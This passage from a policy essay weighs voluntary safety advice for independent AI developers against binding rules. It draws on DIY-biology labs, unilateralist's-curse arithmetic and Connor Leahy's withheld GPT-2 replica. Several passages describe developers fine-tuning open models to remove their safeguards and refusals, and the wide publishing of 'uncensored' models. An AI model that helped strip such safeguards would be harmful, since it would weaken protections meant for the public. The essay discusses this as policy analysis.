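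All five partners are very large companies, and CAISI has not advertised a way for an individual to submit a model. It does examine some open-weight models after their release, including GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026. These assessments can help a person who plans to fine-tune one of the models by showing what it can already do, though they can't show what the fine-tuning has changed.

CAISI also writes guidance. NIST is asking for public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. A developer with a biological model might learn from the draft how to design a test, but would still have nobody to ask whether the result was alarming.

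A public agency is less likely than a volunteer panel to run out of money, but an election can change what it advises on and whom it serves. The centre opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration gave it its present name and a new emphasis in 2025. NIST's website now also calls it CAISSI, with the extra S standing for superintelligence. When Senator Mark Warner welcomed the June order, he complained that the administration had "hastily dismantled" earlier safeguards that it now needed to rebuild.

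Britain's AI Security Institute, which measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking, also works mostly with large developers. Levi and colleagues describe its pre-release testing as voluntary, though more institutionalised than the American arrangement. Like CAISI, it is not set up to take individual requests. But since 2024 it has given away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. A developer can use Inspect to put a model through hundreds of test questions, record the answers and score them automatically. This saves a person testing alone much of the programming, but they still have to interpret the scores.

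### Europe's help desk and sandboxes

Of these services, only the European Union's invites questions from anybody. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places legal duties on people who supply or use AI, with heavier duties for riskier uses. In October 2025 the European Commission opened an AI Act Service Desk, where people can send questions about the law through an online form. Its website also has a searchable copy of the Act and a questionnaire that helps developers work out which duties apply to them.

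A lone developer could get useful answers there. Someone who fine-tunes a large open model may worry about becoming legally responsible for it as though they had built it. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. A hobbyist with a rented chip will not come close to that. The builder of an email agent could ask whether it must tell recipients that they are dealing with a machine.

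But these answers are about the law. The Act exempts much free and open-source AI from its requirements, so a developer with a worrying open model may correctly be told that they have no duties under it. The developer could easily take this to mean that the model is safe.

The Act's regulatory sandboxes come closer to safety advice. A sandbox is a programme in which a developer builds and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision, following an agreed plan. The regulator helps identify and reduce risks, and can suspend the tests if a serious danger remains. At the end, the regulator writes a report that the developer can use as evidence that it has met the Act's requirements. Participants who follow the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaching the Act, although anyone they injure can still sue them. This protection puts the principle of advising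 before punishing into law, and gives developers a reason to show their work to a regulator early.

An individual can apply to a sandbox, because the Act's definition of a provider includes natural persons. Small businesses get priority and normally pay nothing. As passed, the Act required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with others, but the EU has since moved to delay parts of the law, so access depends on where a developer lives. Applicants also have to pass a selection process and work through a plan that may take months. A two-person start-up with a medical product might find this worthwhile. Someone who wants to publish a fine-tuned model the day after finishing it would not, and the regulator would have little reason to choose them.

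That developer can write to the Service Desk about the law, download Inspect and read NIST's draft, but none of these agencies currently offers to look at the model before Sunday and say whether it is safe to release.

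## The case that voluntary support is too weak

Even if an agency did look at that developer's model before Sunday and advised against releasing it, the developer could still publish it. Sceptics of voluntary support argue that where one release can do wide and lasting harm, a scheme that anyone may ignore can't be the main protection. They can still want developers to have good advice, but they worry about those who never ask for it, or who ask and dislike the answer.

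Campaigners already make this argument about large companies. In September 2026, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations wrote to the US Senate asking for binding safety standards. In the letter, which is on the website of ARI (2026), they complain that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Those companies have lawyers and investors, and reputations to protect. A lone developer has less to lose by ignoring advice, and outsiders may never find out that anyone gave it.

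### Mistakes that stay in the building

Community labs have a good safety record, and Mehlman and colleagues knew of no reports of dangerous lapses in them. Sceptics reply that this may have more to do with the organisms than with the people. Most of the labs allow only biosafety level 1 work, although Counter Culture Labs, in the San Francisco area, also permits some at level 2, where the hazards are moderate. Forgetting to bleach a culture of baker's yeast before pouring it away does almost no harm, but the same lapse with tuberculosis could kill people. Careless work with yeast leaves the same accident record as careful work, so we can't infer from that record how the same people would manage something dangerous.

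Biology also gives other people more chances to step in. BioCurious requires its members to tell the lab about every reagent before it arrives, and to keep genetically modified material in the lab where they made it. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA have agreed to ship only to business addresses. This check is weak, since amateurs report that suppliers don't verify that the business exists, but a buyer without a business still has to deceive the supplier.

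A home laboratory can attract attention too. Silva (2026), in *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid*, reported that authorities and hazardous-materials crews responded for the second time that year to the home of an 18-year-old doing independent cancer research in California. The family's lawyer called the incident a misunderstanding over legal chemicals. The response may have been excessive, but someone had noticed the chemicals, whereas a person who fine-tunes a model on a rented machine has nothing at home for a neighbour to notice.

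*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, and that licence terms do little to control their use. Meta prohibited military use of its open models, but people connected with China's military allegedly used them anyway. The paper also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, apparently harmless changes that standard tests often missed. A developer could therefore publish an unsafe model without having done anything that felt risky.

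In some ways AI is the less dangerous field. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, whereas a downloaded model does nothing until someone runs it, and defenders can run it too. Most new models also resemble ones that are already public, so publishing them adds little risk. The sceptics' argument is about the rare release that adds a lot of risk. DIY biology has had few comparable cases, because its labs have mostly avoided dangerous organisms.

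### The Las Vegas garage

People outside the amateur movement have been less cautious. On 31 January 2026, police in Las Vegas searched a house after a tip that it contained a biological laboratory. They sent in a robot first and took air samples (Associated Press, *1 person is arrested after a suspected biolab found at Las Vegas*, 2026). Most of the suspicious material was in a locked garage, where officers found refrigerators full of vials, large containers of unknown liquids and a centrifuge (ABC News, 2026). Police arrested the property manager and said there was no threat to the public.

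The house belonged to Jia Bei Zhu, who had been in federal custody since 2023 over an unauthorised laboratory in Reedley, California. His lawyer denied that Zhu was involved in any laboratory at the Las Vegas house. A court has since convicted Zhu over the Reedley operation. In August it postponed sentencing to allow a motion for a new trial, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported a further delay in October.

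The contents of the garage turned out to be less alarming than the first reports suggested. According to KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*, the FBI said that most of the items were consistent with parts for medical test kits. The garage also held old influenza samples, which genetic sequencing showed were not engineered. SNCTC's *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a briefing from the region's counter-terrorism centre, reports that the laboratory had tested only 15 of 1,266 samples and that many materials had decayed in poor storage. Investigators suspected that the material was left over from Reedley or from an abandoned plan to open a laboratory in Las Vegas.

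Howell (2026), in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, writes that Zhu apparently kept running the Las Vegas laboratory while in custody. The evidence better fits a house used for storage than a working laboratory, but storage can also be dangerous, and several visitors to the house reported falling severely ill. Conditions were worse at the Reedley site, where federal health officials identified at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and tuberculosis.

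Zhu's business was selling test kits, so the case is weak evidence about hobbyists and better evidence about what happens to people who ignore safety guidance. Howell points out that most American biosafety rules apply only to federally funded research, and that private laboratories do about a quarter of the country's work on pathogens. A congressional committee found that nobody monitors for unauthorised laboratories. The Reedley laboratory was found by chance, and the boxes in Las Vegas had been in the house since late 2023. The counter-terrorism centre listed the lack of clear legal authority to regulate or investigate such places among its main lessons. Finding a garage full of refrigerators took more than two years, and a dangerous model on a rented server would be much harder to find.

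### When everyone means well

An advice service is for people with good intentions, but a group of such people can still cause harm even if most of them would act safely after careful thought. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains the problem. If any one of several people can take an action alone, the decision effectively rests with whoever is most optimistic about it. The more people there are, the more likely it is that somebody's optimism is mistaken. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other landowners could have done so and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

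In the paper's model, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Nobody is selfish, and the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the typical error is as large as the harm, *p* is about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

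Advice works by lowering *p*, the chance that a developer wrongly decides that publishing is safe. Suppose 20 developers have each worked out how to fine-tune a model so that it gives real help with making a pathogen. Each wants to publish it for vaccine research, and each has a *p* of 5%. These invented figures show how much advice would have to achieve.

| Advice | Chance that at least one developer releases the model |
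|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Halves the risk for all 20 | 40% |
| Halves the risk for 10, and the other 10 take none | 54% |
| Removes the risk for 10, and the other 10 take none | 40% |

If 20 developers each have an independent 5% risk of causing a release, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Advice that halved every developer's risk would lower that chance to 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Advice that eliminated the risk but reached only half of the developers would do no better. To bring the chance of a release below 5%, every developer would have to follow advice that cut their individual risk from 5% to about 0.26%.

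These results depend on the first release doing most of the damage. Without advice, the 20 developers would produce one wrongful release on average, and advice that halved everybody's risk would reduce that to half a release. If they were building email agents that might each spam different users, advice would prevent half of the harm, which is well worth a few volunteers' time. But if one of them published the pathogen model, it would hardly matter that the other nineteen held back. So the sceptics' arithmetic applies to a small class of releases and is a poor argument against advice in general.

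It also assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. If all 20 relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to be right or wrong together. The chance of any release would then be closer to 5%, but when it happened, most of them would release at once.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the curse, some of them voluntary. People can share what they know before deciding, or hold a vote and abide by it. They can also act only when their own estimate of an action's value is well above zero, because others may have seen the same opportunity and declined. In one version of the model, where the values of possible actions vary about as much as people's errors, the best threshold is 0.54 of a typical error for two people and one typical error for four. A developer working alone doesn't know how many others have considered the same release, but an advisory service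 that had heard from six of them could say, without naming anyone, that all six held back.

Voluntary restraint has worked on a large scale at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain genetic engineering experiments until they had discussed the dangers, and the moratorium held until they met at Asilomar, California, the following February. But few laboratories could do these experiments then, and their scientists largely knew one another. Connor Leahy also withheld his copy of GPT-2 after others persuaded him to, but thousands of people who don't know one another can now fine-tune a capable model.

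*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on an online forum, argues that people who act against the majority have done far more good than harm. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing in hospitals, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Society already has plenty of ways to punish dissent, and a rule in favour of conformity would add another. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved history on balance. The post also accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, and it asks people who want restraint to argue from specific harms, which would be a sensible rule for an adviser too. Telling a developer that their model answers questions about growing a virus, which the original model refused to answer, gives them a better reason to wait than telling them that somebody might misuse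 it.

### What sceptics would add

One proposal is to put legal safety duties on whoever first publishes the weights of a powerful model. Training such a model takes far more money than fine-tuning one, so regulators would have only a few dozen organisations to supervise, and most of these have staff who can run tests. These organisations could also make their models harder to misuse. Özcan and colleagues describe early work on training models to resist tampering and on removing dangerous knowledge before release, though neither is reliable yet. If these methods worked, a hobbyist's mistake would matter less because fine-tuning would bring out fewer dangerous abilities.

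The main difficulty is that the publishers are in different countries. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and an American law might only change which company publishes first. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw that if everyone defers to their own national law, the decision passes to the country most optimistic about the action. Özcan and colleagues saw something similar among companies in 2025. Anthropic was applying special precautions to a model because it might help with weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks.

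Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which access depends on how safe the developer can show a model to be. Most models would stay freely downloadable. For a model above some danger threshold, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, much as scientists must pass vetting before they get patients' data from medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled online environment where they can experiment without getting the weights.

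This would suit a university laboratory better than an independent developer, who may have no credentials to verify. Sandboxes could make up for some of the loss if they allowed fine-tuning, but someone would have to pay for the machines and supervise the users. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

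Liability is simpler. If developers had to pay for the harm their models caused, they would have a reason to seek advice before release and to follow it. Courts can already hear such claims in principle, but Mehlman and colleagues list three obstacles in biology: the victim may not know who ran the experiment, the experimenter may live abroad, or there may be too little money to pay the damages. All three can apply to someone who publishes a model under a pseudonym. A student with little money also has much less to lose in a lawsuit than a wealthy company does.

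Amateur radio could be a model for a lighter kind of rule, sometimes called a soft licence. Anyone in the United States may listen, but people need a licence to transmit. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes the rules and grants the licences. As Mehlman and colleagues explain, licensed hobbyists volunteer to give the written tests, and volunteer coordinators prepare the questions under agreements with the FCC. The entry-level test has 35 multiple-choice questions from a published list, and candidates need 26 correct answers. Passing harder tests gives access to more frequencies. Operators must regularly transmit a call sign that identifies them, and the FCC can fine them or take away their licences.

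Mehlman and colleagues raise the possibility of a similar licence for people who buy materials for genetic engineering. The government or a group of community labs could issue it. For AI, people could still download and modify models freely but would need a licence to publish one above a certain level of danger. Hosts such as Hugging Face could ask for the licence number at upload. The test could cover how to run standard evaluations, how fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, and which results call for an expert. This would reach developers who don't know there is anything to ask, like the amateur who assumed that work with soil bacteria was level 1. Experienced developers would write the questions, so the test might seem less like an imposition from outside.

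But the licence would test the developer's knowledge, and even a knowledgeable person can misjudge a particular model. Radio is also easier to police, because other operators have a reason to complain about interference and can trace a transmitter with a directional aerial. An unlicensed developer could upload a model from anywhere, perhaps to a host that doesn't ask for a licence.

Any such scheme needs a way to decide which models count as dangerous. Rules for other hobbies often rely on something measurable. American owners must register a recreational drone if it weighs more than 0.55 pounds, and they need special certification if it weighs more than 55 pounds. Lawmakers have mostly measured AI models by the computing power used to train them.

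### Whom the frontier laws cover

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers any "person" who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so an individual could qualify in principle. But its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also concentrates on large developers. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider must assess and reduce that risk even if the model's weights are open.

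Hardly any individual could afford to reach these thresholds. A rented H100 chip might perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, and 10^26 about $140 million. When people fine-tune someone else's model, the computation already used to train it doesn't count toward their total. California's rule covers only people who use the threshold amount of computing power themselves, and Europe's one-third rule for fine-tuning has much the same effect. California's threshold is roughly 270,000 times the computation used for RoseTTAFold, the small protein program.

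Congress was considering stronger measures by the end of 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, although the June 2026 order describes its review as voluntary.
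- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

All three are about advanced models, so they would probably not cover most of what independent developers make. The harder case is a person who modifies someone else's very capable open-weight model. Whether that person needed approval would depend on how the bill defines an advanced model and its developer. A hobbyist could need a government licence for an evening's fine-tuning if the definition is broad, but a narrow definition could let somebody strip the safeguards from an approved model and publish the result.

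Existing laws bind the companies that publish powerful models and barely affect independent developers. This is reasonable if the danger comes mainly from the original model, but it doesn't address small biological tools or most agents. Voluntary advice is close to the only safety check on those before release, however weak sceptics think it is.

### Would binding rules do better?

Supporters of voluntary schemes reply that rules can be ineffective too. California's legislature responded to Josiah Zayner injecting himself with DNA in 2017 by unanimously passing a law on gene-therapy kits. Since 2020, sellers have had to label these kits as not for self-administration. According to an article that Mehlman and colleagues cite, no product on sale met the law's definition of a kit, so the law did not change what amateurs could buy.

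Enforcement is difficult even when a rule applies. The US Food and Drug Administration claims authority over home-made gene therapies, but Mehlman and colleagues note that it might need a warrant to inspect a home and couldn't afford to police thousands of them. By 2023 the agency had taken no enforcement action against individual amateurs. A regulator of independent AI developers would have many more people to watch, often living abroad and using invented names. Some would also argue that publishing a model is a form of speech. Mehlman and colleagues warn that an outright ban on amateur genetic experiments could violate American protections for free speech and scientific inquiry.

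Rules may also drive away people who would have accepted help. Mehlman and colleagues regard this as the most important reason to keep relying on self-regulation, because amateurs who go underground may run risky experiments out of the community's sight. A licence for publishing models could have the same effect. A conscientious developer would take the licensing test, but a hasty one might open a new account under another name and not tell anyone about the project, even an adviser.

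This reply is strongest against rules for individuals. It is weaker against duties on large hosts or on the companies that train powerful models, because a regulator can find them without searching anyone's home. A company could move abroad, but it would struggle to hide a data centre or a website with millions of users. Under such duties, developers could also keep asking for advice without admitting to an offence.

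Mehlman and colleagues judged the self-regulation of unconventional genetic experiments "adequate at this time" for several reasons. Federal agencies seemed to control the products that reached the market, the FBI watched for bioterrorism, and community labs supervised their members well enough. Self-experimenters didn't appear to have caused serious harm. Work with dangerous infectious agents required more sophistication than most home laboratories had.

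Mehlman and colleagues published this in March 2023, the same month officials searched the Reedley laboratory. The Reedley case weakens any assumption that dangerous organisms stay in the hands of people trained to handle them. It doesn't refute their argument, which was about experimenters, because the laboratory belonged to a business selling test kits. But they were less confident about self-regulation than their verdict might suggest. A community can do little more than disapprove of or exclude a rogue member, and Mehlman and colleagues thought this might explain why no similar hobby, from drones to amateur radio, relies on self-regulation alone.

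Their reason about sophistication applies least well to AI. A beginner with a dangerous microbe still has to learn to grow it, whereas downloading a model that is good at hacking gives a beginner much of the skill. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence that open models are safe, because the models' abilities are changing so quickly.

Mehlman and colleagues would reconsider outside regulation if serious safety lapses occurred. Waiting for a lapse is reasonable for a community lab working with yeast and harmless *E. coli*, because the first one will probably be small and the lab can change its rules the next day. With a powerful open-weight model, the first lapse could be the release itself, and new rules would not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

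## Do the developers who need advice ask for it?

Supporters and sceptics of voluntary advice disagree mainly about who would use it. An advice service could prevent a good deal of harm if people about to make a risky release tend to ask for help, or would if asking were easy. If they don't want help, even an excellent service would mostly reassure people who were already careful.

Independent developers fall roughly into three groups. Some already ask for advice. Others would ask if they knew whom to approach, expected a quick and civil answer, and didn't think asking could get them into trouble. The rest don't want advice, because they see nothing to discuss or have already made up their minds. It is unclear how large these groups are. A developer's attitude to authority is a poor predictor of which group they are in. In the best-documented case, Connor Leahy, the student who copied GPT-2,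 set out to override OpenAI's decision to hold the model back and ended up respecting it.

### A student with a release date

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of coherent text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company published a small version and kept back the larger ones, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters. It feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media.

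Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time, decided to build his own copy of GPT-2. He had never worked with this kind of model or with the chips he would train it on. According to his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the project took about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800.

The much larger expense was computing power, which Google provided for free. According to Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study based on interviews with AI researchers, Google had lent Leahy some chips, but they had too little memory for such a large model. He had more or less given up when Google's staff wrote to ask for feedback on the hardware. He mentioned what he had been trying to do, and they offered him a far more powerful system. Leahy estimated that the computing power he used was worth about $43,000.

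On 6 June he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". In a companion essay of about 11,000 words, he explained his reasons and gave an email address for objections. He was asking for advice only about this last and largest release. By then he had already published his code and two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than any GPT-2 model then available to the public.

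Leahy invited anyone on the internet to argue with him, even though he seemed like the kind of developer an advice service would never reach. He told Shevlane that he distrusted authority and had assumed OpenAI was hoarding GPT-2 out of greed. He also found the project more attractive because OpenAI had made the model sound frightening. By his own account, he read every reply to his invitation. Most of the people who wrote to him favoured publishing.

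### Two conversations

Leahy had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he had talked for about an hour by video with Jack Clark, who ran the company's policy team, and two of GPT-2's developers. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had published, with examples such as Russia's social media campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried about the harm his model might do, but he still intended to release it.

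Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies how to make extremely capable AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that publishing this model would probably do little direct harm, but he worried about the precedent. He expected somebody to eventually build a much more dangerous system, and thought it would help if researchers were by then used to delaying a release when they had doubts. By releasing the model despite OpenAI's caution, Leahy would make that habit harder to establish.

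Leahy changed his mind immediately. He told Shevlane that he didn't want to be the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm. He also regretted supporting a culture in which researchers published everything and made fun of anyone who didn't. On 13 June, a week after announcing the release, Leahy (2019) said he had cancelled it.

Specific harms weren't enough to persuade Leahy to wait, although an adviser might expect them to be the most persuasive reason. Shlegeris may have been easier to believe because he didn't exaggerate the danger. But an adviser couldn't use his argument often, because it applies to almost any model, and developers would soon stop consulting someone who kept telling them to withhold harmless work.

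### A much weaker copy

Before Leahy cancelled the release, he learned that his model was far worse than he had thought. OpenAI had helped him test it, and he published the results in *Addendum*. The scores are perplexities, which measure how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

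| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| Passages from novels (LAMBADA) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| News reports (Penn Treebank) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had assumed that similar code and at least as much hardware would produce a similar model. His own evaluation didn't reveal his mistake, because he had mixed test material into the training data and used measures whose math he didn't understand. He now thought his copy was less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February. He still held it back, partly because he believed its faults were easy to fix and somebody could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model.

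The advice therefore prevented very little direct harm, but it corrected a large mistake about what the model could do. Leahy had overestimated his model, but a developer who tested a stronger one as carelessly could just as easily underestimate it. The people who had built the original model helped him find the error within a week. Help like that gives developers a reason to get in touch even if they aren't worried about safety.

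### Argument or attention?

Readers of an online forum disagreed about what had changed Leahy's mind. Some thought it was mainly the attention, because he had written about his own lack of standing and well-known researchers then treated him with respect. One reader suggested that if they had made the same arguments insultingly, he would have published the model out of spite. Holding back also let him save face once the model proved weak. In a comment under his post, Leahy agreed that his decision was symbolic and said this had affected his thinking.

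Others replied that if friendly attention from an important company had been enough to change his mind, he would have changed it after the call with OpenAI. They also pointed out that he had responded to the substance of many snide comments.

The order of events suggests that Leahy needed a new argument. But he already admired MIRI's work, so we can't tell how much the argument itself persuaded him and how much the person making it did. The first call had also led him to see OpenAI as a group of people like himself rather than a behemoth, which probably made him more willing to listen during the second. An advice service can easily be polite. It may find it harder to recruit advisers whom self-taught hackers respect, and these may not be the people a government or a large company would choose.

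One participant in the discussion thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately and waited a few days before issuing a public ultimatum. This would have been more considerate, but it might have brought him less advice. Shlegeris reportedly confirmed that he wouldn't have spoken to Leahy if the plan hadn't been public. A developer who announced a copy of a less famous model would probably have heard from nobody.

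Leahy changed his mind about releasing one model but did not come to oppose release in general. EleutherAI, which he helped to found in 2020, set out to build an open copy of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. The group defended this in *why release a large language model*, arguing that safety researchers needed access to such models and that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing its paper on GPT-3. It also invited anyone with concerns to get in touch. In a later podcast, Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, Leahy said the group had never believed that everything should be public and would have withheld a model of unprecedented size. Advisers can't expect a developer to agree with them every time. Someone who weighs each release and invites objections is about as much as they can hope for, although a sceptic could conclude that the persuasion had worn off within about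 a year.

### The students who got no reply

On 20 August 2019 OpenAI reported that coordination between developers was "difficult, but possible". It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a model of the largest size. Two days later, two master's students at Brown University published one.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had no previous experience with language models. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model that other researchers had published, and estimated that training their copy of GPT-2 took about $50,000 worth of computing. *OpenGPT-2* gives two reasons for releasing the copy. First, if two beginners could replicate GPT-2, many other people could too. Second, such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help people defend themselves against misuse. The copy scored about as well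 as the original on most tests. OpenAI's policy team never spoke to the two students, although the company's senior staff had given an hour of their time to another student whose model barely worked.

The students emailed some of GPT-2's authors with technical questions and got no reply. They didn't ask whether to publish, and they didn't tell OpenAI's policy team about their plans. They saw the project partly as a test of OpenAI's policy, so they might have gone ahead whatever anyone told them. But a conversation about the technical questions could have alerted OpenAI to the project and given it a chance to make its case, as it had with Leahy. A stranger's question about evaluation may be the only warning an engineer gets before a release.

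Google did know about the project, because it had again supplied free computing power, worth about $500,000 over ten training runs. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google's staff had asked the students to release the model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention and they didn't want press reports about Google handing out "dangerous compute". Shevlane thinks Google wanted to show that its chips were better than Nvidia's for training such models. Gokaslan's account complicates the case for attaching conditions to computing power. A supplier is well placed to ask about a release, but Google reportedly discouraged the kind of announcement that had brought Leahy advice.

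OpenAI's figure of more than five groups is limited evidence that developers seek advice, because the company did not report how many of the groups were individuals, who had approached whom, or whether anybody changed their plans as a result. It admitted that such conversations were hard to arrange because they involved proprietary systems and it was unclear whom to contact. Established research teams did not always consult OpenAI. According to Shevlane, the Grover team did not contact OpenAI before its first release. Researchers at the software company Salesforce consulted staff at Partnership on AI, but not OpenAI's policy team, before publishing a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September.

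Even if Leahy's copy had been as good as he first believed, his decision not to release it would have delayed public access to such a model by less than two months. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Little harm seems to have followed. OpenAI released its own full version in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. If the model had been more dangerous, the unanswered emails might have mattered far more than the successful conversation.

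### Afraid to ask

Leahy was willing to attach his name to his plans, but other people don't ask for advice because they worry about who will see their question. DIYbio.org faced this problem with its Ask a Biosafety Expert service. Within an hour of Bobe announcing the free advice kits in June 2014, Marc Juul, a member of the mailing list, objected that the service might expose people to a visit from the authorities. Someone could trace users through their internet addresses even if they left out their names. Juul wanted a prominent warning and instructions for using Tor.

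Cathal Garvey, another member, doubted that the service would attract much surveillance, but thought nobody should avoid asking a safety question for fear of a raid like the one on Steve Kurtz, the Buffalo artist.

Bobe first gave practical reasons for not making secrecy a priority. Many people gave their names voluntarily, and the Wilson Center's survey suggested that many amateurs preferred to work openly. Bobe also had very little money and wanted to spend it where demand was greatest. Bryan Bishop replied that the survey was skewed towards people who would not ask for tools like Tor. The questions Bobe received were no better a guide to demand, because people don't write to a service they distrust.

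The next morning Bobe was more sympathetic. He wrote that a secure hotline might be important for people who would not otherwise ask, but he was reluctant to promise one. Recent security failures had shown that supposedly safe systems often weren't, and a link to Tor might give people false confidence. Even a careful person could reveal their identity through the details of their question. He thought it might be best just to warn people that the service was not anonymous.

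Anonymity can also make the advice worse. A professional biosafety officer usually knows the laboratory, its equipment and its staff. Bobe's volunteers sometimes lacked even minimal context, and he was considering letting people send photographs and videos of their workspaces. A photograph might show an adviser that a spare bedroom has no ventilation, but it could also help someone identify the person who works there.

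This conflict is less severe for AI developers at first, because an adviser can learn a lot by running a model, and the file doesn't have to carry its maker's name. But if the developer later publishes the model, the adviser can match it to the file they tested and could easily identify a developer who ignored a warning. The adviser would also have a copy of a possibly dangerous model from someone they may be unable to contact. Third Opinion asks people to leave out confidential details, which works better for questions about a company's conduct than about what a model can do.

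An advice service could let anyone ask a general question anonymously and give specific answers to developers willing to share their model. It would need to tell people in advance what it records, how long it keeps the records and when it would contact the authorities. Someone who gets a useful general answer may then feel safe enough to share more.

### Developers who don't want advice

Publishing models with their safeguards removed has grown from scattered experiments into what may be a widespread practice. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 Hugging Face repositories of such models and attributed more than 60% of the downloads to the top 5% of publishers. For these publishers, the whole appeal of the models is that they don't refuse requests. Some want help with dark fiction or security research without being lectured, and few are likely to think they have overlooked a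 risk, so a faster or more private advice service would make little difference to them.

But a small share of publishers accounts for most of the downloads, so an adviser could write to the most popular ones without waiting for them to ask. Some might reject a general request to stop but agree to a narrow one, such as leaving alone a new model that is unusually good at biology. Leahy was also fairly sure he was right, but changed his mind when somebody gave him a reason he hadn't considered.

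This would not reach the many smaller publishers, and a model with a rare and dangerous skill might do harm after only a few downloads. If a publisher hears the argument and isn't persuaded, any protection has to come from someone else, such as the host, a regulator or the company that trained the original model.

### Getting more developers to ask

The simplest improvement is to answer quickly. Leahy was talking to OpenAI within a day of his announcement, with more than three weeks left before his deadline. Ask a Biosafety Expert took far longer to answer, and a hobbyist with a finished model may not wait.

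Advisers should also welcome technical questions. Gokaslan and Cohen wrote to GPT-2's authors for help with evaluation, and Leahy turned out to need the same kind of help. A service that offered to check test results would attract developers with no particular worries about safety. The results would also help advisers decide which models to discuss with their developers at greater length.

Some people will never think to ask for advice, so someone else has to raise the subject. Every JOGL microgrant holder interviewed by researchers knew about the biosafety guidelines, which suggests that funders can raise it. Shevlane argues that large companies were better able to hold back models like GPT-2 because they review papers before publication and employ people to think about risks. A researcher at such a company may get advice without asking for it.

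Leahy wanted a culture in which researchers could say they were unsure about a release and take their time without anyone laughing at them. Advisers could help by publishing, with permission, cases in which a developer waited a few weeks and then released a better-tested model. Developers would then see delay as an ordinary part of the work, and would not think that asking for advice committed them to abandoning the project.

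It is hard to estimate how many more developers would ask if advisers did all this. Leahy's case is unusually well documented because he announced his plans and later gave interviews. Developers who decide against asking, or who quietly take a friend's advice, usually leave no record. Studies of employees are not a good substitute. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers about the risks of AI agents, but the researchers chose people who already had experience dealing with such risks.

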